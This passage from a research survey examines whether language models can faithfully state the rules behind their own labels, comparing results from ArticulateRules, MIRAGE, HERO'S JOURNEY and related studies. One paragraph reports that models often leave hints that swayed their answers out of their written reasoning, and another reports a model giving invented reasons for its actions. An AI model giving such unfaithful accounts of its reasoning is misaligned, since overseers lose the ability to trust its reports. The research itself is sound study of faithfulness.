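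More recent work finds that models still make errors when a rule takes many steps to apply. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could say if every number in a sequence was positive. One version of the prompt told it to assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This helped on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the general point that models go wrong over many steps even when they have the right plan and all the knowledge they need. Llama-3.1-70B came out in 2024, and current models can presumably manage much longer sequences before they fail.

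*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests rule-finding in text games. Models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task. For people, the correlation was 0.85. Some of the models' success may have come from looking up similar cases they had already seen. The correlation would also appear if stronger models were better at both stating rules and playing.

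### What running the rule as code guarantees

A program can apply the rule without the model's mistakes, and the examples can't make any label depart from the rule. Using a program also helps on unfamiliar inputs. When Qiu and colleagues tested lists of numbers longer than those in the examples, accuracy fell less for rules run as code than for GPT-4's direct answers.

The stated rule is faithful for the combined system of model and program, because the code produces the labels and anyone who reads it knows how the system labels. That is a good reason to use the method when the aim is labels that people can explain.

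Running the stated rule without error doesn't solve the faithfulness problem for the model, because the model's own labels no longer play any part. On the coloured grids, GPT-4 got 33.1% right when it answered directly from the examples, while running its rules without error gave 18.7% correct answers. The rules therefore don't account for all of what GPT-4 was doing when it answered directly.

The guarantee also covers only the code, not the worded rule behind it. For the lists and grids, GPT-4 translated each worded rule into Python before the program ran it. Qiu and colleagues looked through the translations and found them mostly faithful, and having GPT-4 write its rules directly in Python gave similar scores. But the code may still implement the wrong rule for the task, and it may fail on an input it wasn't written to handle.

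### Written reasoning as a similar case

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer raises the same problem as a rule written before the labels. Both can shape what the model writes next and still leave out something that influenced it. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that favours one option, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model's answer moves to that option. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Anthropic researchers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint as little as 25% of the time for some kinds of hint. It also reports that in newer tests of open-weight models, a keyword search found the hint acknowledged in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. These figures depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In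 *Lie to Me* (2026), one method of classifying the responses gave an overall rate of 69.7% and another gave 82.6%, and they disagreed most about hints that appealed to the user's opinion or to the model's own earlier answer. A keyword search also can't distinguish mentioning a hint from admitting that it decided the answer.

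## Labelling and stating the rule in separate prompts

An experimenter can prevent the stated rule from influencing the labels by asking for the rule and the labels in separate prompts. Both prompts contain the same labelled examples, but one ends with a new input to label and the other with a request for the rule. The model answers each prompt without seeing the other, so its labels are *m*(*x* | *E*), the ones it gives when it hasn't been asked for a rule.

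Using separate prompts is a stricter test because the model can't make its labels and stated rule agree by following what it has just written. They can still agree without the model having any insight into itself, if it works out the same rule from the examples both times. They can also disagree for uninteresting reasons. If the examples fit two rules, the model may label by one and state the other, so the test needs examples that single out one rule. Random variation also causes disagreement. Suppose there are two possible labels and the model gives its usual one 90% of the time. Two labelling runs will then agree on only 82% of inputs (0.9² + 0.1²), and even a perfect description of its usual labels will match its actual labels only 90% of the time. Having the model label the inputs twice gives a rough idea of how much agreement to expect.

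### GPT-3 and GPT-4 on ArticulateRules

Sherburn and colleagues designed ArticulateRules to test labelling and stating the rule in separate prompts. They finished most of the work by June 2023, so the results are for old models. The dataset has 29 types of rule, from "contains the word W" to "the words are in alphabetical order". A program fills in the particular words, generates strings and labels them. It can also alter the strings in 15 ways, such as jumbling letters or swapping a word for a synonym. When the researchers solved the puzzles by hand, they needed at least 16 examples, eight per label, to work out every rule.

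Each prompt in the main test had 64 labelled strings. Half were altered to settle questions such as whether capital letters matter. If the new string the model had to label was altered in one way, none of the examples were altered in that way. The researchers told the model in the prompt that the pattern was very simple and could be explained in plain English. They asked for the most likely pattern behind the labels, either in the model's own words or as a choice between one right and one wrong option.

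For each model, they kept only the three rule types on which it labelled ordinary strings most accurately. All of these averages cover just those three types, which can differ from model to model:

| Model | Labels ordinary strings correctly | Labels altered strings correctly | Picks the right rule from two | States the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |
| GPT-3 | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
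| Curie | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| Babbage | 91.7% | 72.6% | 51.0% | 0% |
| Ada | 95.8% | 82.2% | 51.0% | 0% |

Curie, Babbage and Ada are smaller versions of GPT-3. Each of the three rule types had 32 problems. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly in 69 of 96 answers, and GPT-3 did so in seven. GPT-4 was right on every problem of one type and on about 58% of the problems of the other two.

The 71.9% therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-4 could state a rule from the full set of 29. The table does show that two models can label almost equally well but differ greatly in how well they state the rule. Loo and colleagues make the same point about "wudsy", where accurate labels alone didn't show that a model could state its rule.

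Part of the difference probably comes from GPT-4's training in following instructions, which the original GPT-3 lacked. Sherburn and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because GPT-3 also did badly after they fine-tuned it for the task. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the two-option version, where it only had to compare two rules with 64 examples. Not understanding what kind of answer to write is a less plausible explanation for this failure.

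GPT-4's success is weaker evidence about faithfulness than GPT-3's failure, because a correct statement is necessary for a faithful self-explanation but, as Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge, not sufficient. The request is also only for the pattern behind the labels in the prompt, which a model can state correctly without reference to how it would label anything itself. In the two-option version, a model might choose whichever rule shares more words with the strings.

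### Fine-tuning GPT-3

Sherburn and colleagues also wanted to test a model whose labels closely followed many known rules, but GPT-3 labelled ordinary strings with more than 90% accuracy for only five of the 29 types of rule. Rewording the prompt, varying the number of examples from 2 to 128, adding solved tasks and asking for written reasoning didn't help much.

After fine-tuning on 300 problems with ordinary strings, GPT-3 scored above 90% on 20 types. The researchers chose ten of these types and trained the model on 500 more problems with altered strings. It then scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for all ten. Each problem had 32 labelled examples in the prompt, and the particular words changed from one problem to the next. The training therefore taught GPT-3 to find and apply a rule from examples rather than memorise one rule.

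When the researchers asked this model to state the rule in its own words, it got none right in 200 attempts. They then trained it on 500 correct explanations covering nine of the ten rule types, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each type. After this training, the model got 12 of 200 right. It scored 40% on rules requiring two given words in alphabetical order, 15% on "contains the word W and a digit", 5% on "contains the word W", and zero on the other seven types. Paraphrasing the explanations to make them more varied, adding written reasoning and changing the training settings made no significant difference.

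In the two-option version, before any training on explanations, the model picked the right rule 54% of the time on average, but only 8% of the time for "does not start with the word W" and 17% for "does not contain the word W". Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have consistently preferred the wrong option on those two rules. Choosing the option with the most familiar words could produce this, since the correct rule names a word that the True strings lack or don't start with. Training on other rule types raised the average to 79%, but the model still scored only 50% on the alphabetical-order rules, the type it was best at stating. Recognising a rule and stating it seem to be different abilities, so a score on one is a poor substitute for a score on the other.

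GPT-3's labels may also have followed the intended rules less closely than the 90% figures suggest. Sherburn and colleagues repeated the training with one kind of alteration left out, to test how the model handled unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy passed 90% on all ten types of rule when the new alteration was an inserted instruction, on six when it was a space inside a word, and on only three when it was text formatting. For "contains the word W", its accuracy on strings with unfamiliar formatting was 70%. The intended rule therefore described the model's labels imperfectly, but the model's own answers didn't describe them better. The researchers read hundreds of these answers and found none that differed from the intended rule and still fitted the examples.

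They suggest, but didn't test, that fine-tuning may have added something like a simple classifier, which turns the model's final internal state into True or False in a way the model can't describe. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* reports a similar failure in later experiments, where models trained to solve tasks without writing any reasoning gave invented reasons for their actions. These models could sometimes state the rule when the task was to sort a list, but perhaps only because sorting was the most likely guess.

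### Which parts of the rule go wrong

ArticulateRules marks each answer only as right or wrong. MIRAGE, an earlier benchmark, also judged each rule as a whole, and it too found that models labelled new cases correctly without stating the right rule. Liu and colleagues scored the parts of each rule separately, so their results show which parts the models got wrong.

Each item has seven or eight attributes, each of which is low, medium or high. A rule sets conditions on three or four of them, such as "x1 is low or medium", and the other four don't affect the label. Depending on the kind of rule, an item is labelled HELP if it meets all the conditions, at least one, or at least *m* of them. There were 16 rules of each kind, 48 in total, and the prompt specified the kind of rule.

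The models saw 100 or 200 examples, half with each label. Liu and colleagues checked every allowed rule and confirmed that only the correct one fit the examples in 47 of the 48 cases with 100 examples, and in all 48 with 200. The median number of examples needed to single out the correct rule ranged from 14 to 52, depending on the kind of rule and the number of conditions. Ambiguity in the examples therefore can't explain the models' errors.

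The researchers tested four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters on new items, again half with each label. Each cell gives the accuracy of the model's direct labels, followed by the accuracy of labels from its stated rule:

| Model | All conditions | At least one condition | At least *m* conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83%, 63% | 80%, 50% | 73%, 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73%, 56% | 74%, 51% | 71%, 51% |
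| Gemma-2-27B | 72%, 58% | 77%, 50% | 67%, 51% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 77%, 52% | 69%, 51% | 68%, 51% |

Outside the "all conditions" column, the stated rules scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The direct labels always scored higher, though they were far from perfect.

The paired comparison gave similar results for the other models as for Qwen (84 to 18). Only the direct label was right on 76 items for Llama, 86 for Gemma and 90 for Mistral, while only the stated rule was right on 33, 34 and 22. Depending on the model, the stated rule was wrong on 32% to 39% of the items that the model had labelled correctly. McNemar's test gave p < 0.0001 for every model, though the earlier caveat about independence applies. For most of the rules, the models did much better when the researchers gave them the correct rule, so difficulty applying rules is not the main reason for the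 gap.

### Rules with too many conditions

The models typically listed too many attributes. The items had 7.5 attributes on average and no rule used more than four, but the models named an average of between 6.6 and 7.5 as relevant. No model ever listed exactly the right attributes, although the prompt included an instruction to list only the ones that mattered.

A simple calculation shows how much damage this does. Suppose items have seven attributes and the rule sets conditions on three of them. A model states those three conditions correctly but adds a condition on each of the other four attributes, and each added condition allows two of the attribute's three levels.

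- If an item must meet all the conditions, the longer rule is still right about every HURT item. A HELP item also has to pass the four extra conditions, which happens with probability (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. With equal numbers of each label, the accuracy is (100% + 20%)/2 = 60%.
- If an item must meet at least one condition, the longer rule is right about every HELP item. It labels a HURT item correctly only if the item fails all four extra conditions, which happens with probability (1/3)⁴, or about 1%. The accuracy is then about 51%.

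These figures are close to the 52–63% and 50–51% in the table. The real rules had other errors as well, but a rule can contain every correct condition and still be nearly useless. Extra conditions also make the rule label almost everything HURT in one case and almost everything HELP in the other.

Even for attributes that mattered, the models often gave the wrong levels. On "at least one condition" rules, they got the levels right for only 5% to 24% of these attributes, and most errors were allowing too many levels. Three models' wrong values for *m* were always too high, while Llama's were too high as often as too low. Liu and colleagues group all these errors as over-specification. But an extra level makes a condition easier to meet, while an extra attribute makes an "all conditions" rule harder to satisfy, so these errors can partly cancel out.

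Overlong rules also appear elsewhere. When the generating rule was "ends with 'sharp'", the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered that the string contains "sharp" and a noun. When it was "contains the word 'broke'", the model added that the word is in position 4 and not capitalised. In another ArticulateRules experiment, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had to reason before labelling a string. The correct rule was that the words are in reverse alphabetical order, but the model collected about two dozen words from the True examples and concluded that a string needs words W, X, Y, Z and then A to V. GPT-4's long "or" rules for "wudsy" look similar.

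Liu and colleagues also used two standard datasets. On Mushroom, which describes real mushrooms, Mistral named 13.4 attributes on average, compared with four in a documented reference rule. Mistral's direct labels were 78% accurate, while its stated rules were 50% accurate. On MONK-1, three of the models named too many attributes, but Llama named too few, averaging 1.8 when three matter. If the researchers used the same answer format, a list of allowed levels, MONK-1 is a less fair test, because its rule depends partly on whether two attributes are equal, which such a list can't express.

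The format may also have encouraged long answers. The models had to write one attribute per line with its allowed levels, and after lines for x1 and x2, a line for x3 is the obvious continuation. Asking for the rule in an ordinary sentence would test this, but Liu and colleagues don't report trying it.

A program can easily detect this kind of error by running the stated rule on the examples in the prompt. In the calculation above, the overlong "all conditions" rule mislabels about four-fifths of the prompt's HELP examples. Asking the model to check its own rule was much less reliable. When Liu and colleagues had models compare their rule with every example and then correct it, the accuracy of Qwen's "all conditions" rules fell from 63% to 56%. Reasoning before stating the rule lowered it to 54%. A few other combinations of model and rule improved by up to five percentage points, but neither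 method helped consistently.

### Supplying part of the answer

To find out what the models were missing, Liu and colleagues gave them parts of the correct rule along with the examples, then counted how often the stated rule was equivalent to the correct one. Without help, the two were equivalent for 6% of Qwen's "all conditions" rules and in no other case. Telling the models how many conditions to look for, or which levels the conditions allowed, never raised the rate above 9%.

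Naming the relevant attributes raised the rate for "all conditions" rules to between 19% (Gemma) and 84% (Llama), but the rate for the other two kinds of rule stayed at zero. If the models' only problem had been listing too many attributes, naming the relevant ones should have helped with all three kinds, so the models must also have had trouble finding the levels.

When given both the attributes and their levels, the models stated at least 97% of the "all conditions" rules correctly, and at least 81% of the "at least one condition" rules. Liu and colleagues conclude that the parts of a rule need to come together. But for these two kinds of rule, the attributes and levels are the whole answer, so the models only had to copy it. The "at least *m*" rules are more informative, because the models still had to work out *m*. Mistral got all of these rules right, Llama 94%, Qwen 47% and Gemma none.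 These scores don't prove that Mistral and Llama inferred *m* from the examples, because *m* was always two out of three or three out of four, so a default guess of "more than half" would have been correct.

In a further test, the researchers added one wrong level to each supplied condition, for instance changing "low" to "low or medium". To state the rule correctly, a model had to use the examples to correct these conditions instead of copying them. Qwen did this for 97% of the "all conditions" rules, and the other models for between 31% and 66%. On the other two kinds of rule, no model exceeded 38%. A model given a hint about the rule may therefore repeat the hint even when the examples contradict it.

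### Whether there is a rule to state

A model can state the rule behind its labels only if they follow a rule that can be put into words. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 17% to 33% of the direct labels were wrong, so even the correct rule would have described them imperfectly. The researchers scored the stated rules against the correct ones and didn't look for the rule that best fit each model's own labels.

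*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model labels a set of texts according to a prompt, for example by whether a joke ends with a surprise. Another model sees the texts and labels but not the prompt, and writes a prompt that could have produced them. The first model then labels new texts with each prompt, and the researchers calculate the mutual information between the two sets of labels, which measures how much one set reveals about the other. It is zero when the labels are unrelated and at most one bit for yes-or-no labels.

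Spangher and colleagues found it less dependable to compare the wording of the two prompts, although that would be easier. The labelled examples contain traces of the original prompt's wording, so a model can write a rule that sounds right without being able to apply it. As a benchmark, they used rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They also shuffled the labels to measure how much apparent success was due to chance.

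The researchers tested 1,270 concepts from areas such as humour, peer review and code review, using 14 open models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters. They fitted a curve to show how recovery changed as the models became more capable. Recovery reached the benchmark for 321 concepts, which were often local patterns, like the structure of a joke. For another 884, it was still rising among the most capable of these models, and for 65 it levelled off below the benchmark. Many of the 65 depended on knowledge of a social group or the writer's identity, such as a comedian's voice. GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the 14 models, didn't reach the benchmark on any of the 65.

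Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of those 65 concepts, and agreement was moderate or high in 76%. So people can apply a concept consistently even if one model can't convey it to another through a written rule.

The forecasts for individual concepts rest on only 14 models, and the amount recovered was often small, averaging about 0.05 bits in one comparison of 55 concepts. A successful recovery shows only that some rule fits the labels. If a model labelled every long text "coherent", another model could recover a rule about length and predict the new labels well.

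The same method would be a useful control when a model labels consistently but can't state its rule. If another model's rule predicts the labels well, there was a rule to state and the original model missed it. If no outsider can find a rule either, the original model's failure is less surprising and is weaker evidence about its insight into itself.

### Training a model to do both

Training can make models much better at stating rules. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 3,000 "at least *m*" rules. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. One version practised only stating the rule, and another also practised labelling two new items per rule. The test used 570 new rules whose combinations of attributes hadn't appeared in training. The researchers also tested the two kinds of rule left out of training.

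Each cell gives the share of new items labelled correctly, followed by the share of rules stated correctly:

| Training | At least *m* conditions | All conditions | At least one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64%, 0% | 72%, 0% | 66%, 0% |
| Stating only | 50%, 96% | 50%, 95% | 51%, 96% |
| Stating and labelling | 98%, 97% | 97%, 94% | 99%, 98% |

After training, a small model went from stating no rules correctly to stating nearly all of them correctly. It did far better than untrained models up to ten times its size. The skill carried over to new kinds of rule, so the model had done more than memorize answers.

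Some of the improvement may come from regularities in the puzzles. Every item had four more attributes than there were conditions, so seven attributes meant three conditions and eight meant four. The number of attributes also determined *m*, which was always the smallest majority of the conditions. A trained model could learn these regularities and then only need to find the right attributes and levels. Testing with a variable number of irrelevant attributes would show how much the regularities matter.

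Training of this kind might make a model's reports faithful, or it might teach the model a separate skill. The model trained only to state rules is strong evidence that a model can learn to state rules without learning to apply them. It stated 96% of the "at least *m*" rules correctly, but its own labels were no better than guesses. By the limits given earlier, its stated rules could have agreed with its labels on only about 46% to 54% of items, which made them almost useless as descriptions of its own behaviour.

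This may partly be a problem of format. A model trained to write only lists of conditions may no longer answer HELP or HURT sensibly. The reverse could have happened to GPT-3, which had just been trained for hundreds of rounds to answer True or False when Sherburn and colleagues asked it for a sentence. If so, its score of zero is weaker evidence about its self-knowledge than it seems.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant drop in classification accuracy after training Tulu-2, an open model, on explanations in several styles. The training also included general instruction-following data, which may have preserved the model's other abilities.

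After training on both tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's stated rules and labels must agree on at least 95% of the "at least *m*" items, because both are nearly always right. The stated rule therefore predicts the model's labels well on such items, but this doesn't show that the two are connected. The training rewarded the model for stating the generating rule and for giving the labels that rule gives. It never compared the stated rule with the model's own labels, so two unconnected skills would earn the same reward as one shared understanding.

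The model may still use the same understanding for both tasks, since both require finding the same attributes and levels, and a network could reuse that work. Li and colleagues argue that finding the right rule directly improves a model's answers, but their model writes the rule before the answer and can read it. Here the rule is in a different prompt, so the model can't read it when labelling. Liu and colleagues didn't train a version only on labelling. If such a version had become better at stating rules, that would have suggested that the two tasks draw on the same knowledge.

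A more direct test would take the model that can both label examples and state the rule, and retrain it only on labelling, for instance with labels that ignore any condition on x1. If its stated rules then also dropped x1, without training on stating the new rule, they would depend on something that also controls the labels. If they still included x1, they would describe the examples rather than how the model labels them. For now, a separate skill at stating rules explains the results at least as well as faithful reporting does.

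### Newer models

Sherburn and colleagues released ArticulateRules in a form that others can run on new models, but nobody seems to have published results for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) ran a similar test on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with simple grid puzzles, but asked for the rule and the finished grid together, so either answer could have influenced the other.

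*HERO'S JOURNEY*, from June 2026, scores the stated rule and the model's play separately. In four of its eight tasks, the model must choose the weapon that defeats a guardian, and the right weapon depends on the guardian's class and role. In the other four, the model must work out which extra steps to take and when. Accounts of earlier adventures contain enough information to identify the rule. A model judge scores the stated rule from 0 to 1 and gives half marks for a partly correct one.

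The score for play is the share of games won multiplied by the player's efficiency in those games. If there are *n* possible choices and the player succeeds on attempt *t*, the efficiency is

(*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

With five possible weapons, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the third about 0.17, and on the fifth 0. These are the averages over the four tasks of each kind:

| | Choosing a weapon: play | Choosing a weapon: rule | Finding the steps: play | Finding the steps: rule |
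|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

On the weapon tasks, the two OpenAI models played about as efficiently as people but were much worse at stating the rule. The gap between playing and stating the rule was largest in a task with an exception, in which one role always calls for the same weapon whatever the guardian's class. On that task, Gemini scored 0.60 for play and 0 for stating the rule, while people scored 0.78 and 1.

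The comparison makes the models' play look somewhat better than it was, because people lost efficiency by mistyping names and walking to the wrong place. It also included only seven people. But the models could write no more than 512 tokens at a time, and stronger ones were already available. Current models might do much better.

To test whether the models were using the rule at all, the researchers varied how much of the evidence they showed them. On several tasks, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B improved until the accounts were enough to identify the rule, then levelled off. This suggests they were using at least part of the rule, even when they couldn't state it fully. But on one weapon task, their scores were highest before the accounts identified the rule, and rose and fell with the score expected from picking at random among the weapons already mentioned. That pattern is better explained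 by the models copying weapons from the accounts than by their using the rule.

GPT-OSS-120B showed the reverse gap on one of the tasks about steps, scoring 0.42 for the rule but only 0.03 for play. A model can state part of a rule and still fail to carry it out over several moves. When GPT-5.4-mini only had to name the right steps, not act them out, its score on the tasks about steps rose by 0.27 on average.

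## Labelling correctly without the intended rule

A model can label new inputs correctly without applying the intended rule, or any rule short enough to state. It might copy the label of the most similar example, rely on a feature that happens to correlate with the label, or add up many weak clues. If an experimenter then asks for the rule, no short answer fully describes what the model does.

### Similarity, weak cues and memory

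The simplest way to label by similarity is the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the example closest to the new input and copies its label. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the generating rule is "True if the tens digit is even", with 0 as the tens digit of numbers below 10. The prompt contains six examples:

| Number | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | True | True | False | False | True | True |

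For 14, the closest example is 12, so the method correctly labels 14 False. It labels every number from 0 to 29 correctly. Above 29, the closest example is always 27, so the method labels every number True. That is right for the forties, sixties and eighties but wrong for the other decades, so it scores 30 out of 70, or 43%, on the numbers from 30 to 99.

More examples can make the problem harder to notice. Given two examples from each block of ten numbers, up to 97, the method labels every number below 100 correctly, so an experimenter who tests only those numbers will see a perfect score. From 100 to 199, the method always answers False and is right half the time.

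With the original six examples, a short rule describes the method's labels exactly, with numbers from 10 to 19 labelled False and all others True. Often no short rule can do this. If the model labels five-word strings by comparing each one with 32 examples, its labels depend on the details of all the examples. The only short and accurate answer may then be "I go by the most similar example", which describes a method but doesn't let readers predict a label unless they also have the examples.

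Adding up weak cues causes a similar difficulty. Suppose nine features each match the correct label 70% of the time, independently, and the model goes with the majority. Its labels will be right about 90% of the time. If the model names one of the nine features as its rule, that rule will match the model's labels only 72% of the time. A faithful answer would have to list all nine features and say that at least five must be present.

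A model may also have memorised the answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Claude Opus 4.6 for this by removing every example of one category from the prompt and asking for the labels of the removed items. A method that learns only from the prompt can't give a label that doesn't appear there, and the eight standard methods they tried all scored zero. Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer. Garnelo and Czarnecki left datasets like these out of their main experiments.

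### Whether stating a rule is simply harder

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, compared stating a rule with applying it, using short lists of digits. Each rule changes a list by adding some of its numbers together, copying, swapping or overwriting numbers, or multiplying a number and adding a constant. For example, one rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The models saw five examples. In one prompt they had to state the rule, and in another they had to give the output for a new list. These are the results for lists of three numbers, with 500 questions per test:

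| Model | States the rule | Gives the right output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 44% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 26% |

The models were also worse at stating the rule than at giving the right output in nearly all the other versions, which included longer lists, strings of letters and stories about trading. One exception was GPT-4 on lists of eight numbers, where it got 46% of the rules and 42% of the outputs right. Li and colleagues conclude that models often reach the right output without relying on a correct rule.

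But a stated rule has to be right for every list, and a wrong rule can give the right output for one. Suppose the true rule replaces B with A+B, but the model replaces it with twice A. The model will still get [4, 4, 7] right, because A and B are both 4.

To check whether producing outputs was easier than stating the rule, Li and colleagues gave the models three examples and corrupted one so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% on rules and from 66% to 15% on outputs. Claude 3.5's fell from 37% to 7% on rules and from 65% to 22% on outputs. Each score lost between 66% and 81% of its value, and the researchers take these similar losses as evidence that producing outputs was not easier.

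The test shows that the models weren't guessing the outputs, since their success depended on the examples. It doesn't measure difficulty, because a wrong example can reduce correct answers by the same proportion on two tasks even when one is much harder. A model that worked entirely by rules would also do badly on both tasks when an example is wrong, because the examples may no longer fit any simple rule.

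The test is evidence against the simplest form of similarity labelling, in which a model relies only on the closest of the three examples. If a model did this, corrupting one example at random would affect about a third of its answers, but the actual losses were at least twice that.

Another experiment in the same paper answers the objection better. On 200 list puzzles, GPT-4o stated 46% of the rules correctly. When it had to write a rule and then apply it, 56% of its outputs were right, so some of its wrong rules must have worked for the case at hand. When it answered directly, 76% were right. So the greater difficulty of stating a whole rule seems to explain about 10 of the 30 points between its scores for stating rules and for answering directly. Arithmetic errors probably don't explain the rest, because GPT-4o made none in a separate test of the same operations.

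Much of the remaining gap came from how GPT-4o handled the request. With five solved tasks in the prompt, it stated 63% of the rules correctly, while its direct outputs stayed at 76% correct. When it wrote a rule and then applied it, also with five solved tasks, 68% of its outputs were correct, only eight points below its direct answers. With 200 puzzles, some of that difference could be chance. GPT-4o may well have known more than it stated in its rules, but the first comparison greatly exaggerates how much.

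### Near and far examples

Li and colleagues tested for similarity more directly by choosing how close the examples were to the new list. They defined the distance between an example *x* and a test list *t* as the largest difference between numbers in the same position:

*d*(*x*, *t*) = the maximum over *k* of |*xₖ* − *tₖ*|.

So [3, 3, 7] is at distance 1 from [3, 4, 7]. In one version, every example was within distance 1 of the test list. In another, every number in every example differed from the corresponding test number by more than 1. A mixed version had examples with some numbers close and others not. These are the shares of correct outputs for lists of five numbers with five examples:

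| Model | Random examples | Near | Mixed | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 84% | 69% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 90% | 67% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15% | 48% | 15% | 9% |

Near examples are usually less informative about the rule, because their numbers hardly vary. Yet they helped a lot, which is good evidence that the models weren't simply finding the general rule and applying it.

A model that labels correctly may still have used a rule that works only on inputs similar to the examples. If the intended rule is "add B" and B is 4 in every example, "add 4" fits equally well and gives the right output for any test list in which B is also 4. Using such a rule is hard to tell apart from copying a similar example, since both fail on inputs that are very different from the examples.

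Neither method explains all the results. With far examples, GPT-4o still got about half the lists right and Claude 3.5 got 60%. The researchers had each model write and apply a rule for the cases it had solved with far examples, and about 74% of the outputs were right. The models probably used something like the general rule in many of these cases.

Each time GPT-4o got a list right, the researchers also tested it on five more lists, keeping the same examples. With near examples, it could get more than 90% of the new lists right if they were within distance 1 of the first. Accuracy was lower for more distant lists, and in one setting it was only about 50% across all possible lists.

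Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones also solve some cases of a puzzle and fail others. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new grid puzzles in the style of ARC, each with three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight language models they tested, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

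Random slips alone can't explain these results. If the model knew every rule and slipped on 37% of the grids at random, it would solve all ten grids in about 1% of the puzzles and at least one in nearly all of them. It must have done much better on some puzzles than on others. In some cases it may have found a rule that worked for only some of the grids, although some grids are also harder to write out correctly than others.

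Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network on the puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it got 18% of the test grids right and fully solved 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it got 77% right and fully solved 58%. They suggest that with three examples the network relied on partial rules or shortcuts.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell's *PotARCin* (2026) tests a model's command of each ARC rule in five ways, only one of which is producing the output grid. Failures on the other tests can reveal gaps in a model's command of the rule even when its grid is correct.

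### When no simple method fits the labels

Garnelo and Czarnecki compared Claude Opus 4.6 with a large collection of standard classification methods to see which labelled most like Claude. They used 20 tasks in which each input is a point on a plane and the labels form a pattern, such as stripes, spirals or a checkerboard. Claude saw 60 labelled points and then labelled a grid of 400 new ones. The researchers repeated this ten times with the grid in a different order and took the most common label for each point.

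Of 252 versions of the standard methods, a Gaussian process agreed with Claude most often, on 91.6% of the grid points. This method gives nearby examples more influence than distant ones. Copying the label of the nearest example gave the same label as Claude on 91.0% of the points. The methods that best matched another model, Qwen3-235B, were also based on distance.

This is strong evidence that nearby points predict Claude's labels well in two dimensions, but weaker evidence about how Claude arrives at those labels, because any two methods that find roughly the right regions will agree on most of the grid. Claude and the Gaussian process differed mostly near the borders between regions, where the label is hardest to determine.

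The resemblance disappeared when the data had more columns of numbers. On 11 datasets with between 4 and 60 columns, the best-matching standard method agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of the labels. The researchers then let each standard method replace some of its answers with the most common label, more often as the number of columns grew, but this raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points.

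In one test, the researchers turned each point on the plane into as many as 64 columns of numbers, each a weighted sum of the original two. The extra columns added no information, but Claude's accuracy dropped quickly as they were added, while the standard methods stayed level or improved. So Claude's labels on wide tables didn't follow the intended pattern well, and they didn't follow any of the standard methods either. An outsider might find a better description of the labels, but there is no reason to assume that a short one exists.

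In a separate experiment, Claude saw 160 labelled points for each of the 20 tasks on the plane. It had to label 40 new points, explain its rule in words and give a compact formula for it. The researchers then drew the boundary implied by the rule and judged whether it matched the true pattern.

| Labels fit the true pattern | Explanation fits the true pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
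| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

In the four tasks where only the labels fitted, the explanation can't be a good description of how Claude labelled. The ten tasks where neither fitted are harder to interpret, because the labels and the explanation could have been wrong in the same way. The researchers could have used the formulas to count how often each rule matched Claude's own labels, but they report only how each rule compared with the truth.

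The request for a compact formula also ruled out some honest answers. A model that labels each new point by comparing it with 160 examples can't express that method as a short formula, so if it has to give one, it can only make up a plausible rule.

### Rules that fit for an unintended reason

Sometimes a model has a definite rule, but not the one the puzzle's designer intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, by a team led by Claas Beger and Melanie Mitchell, looked for such rules using 480 grid puzzles from ConceptARC, which involve simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Three models from 2025 each gave a rule and a finished grid. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fitted the examples, and wrong rules that didn't fit them.

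The last three columns show what kind of rule accompanied the correct grids:

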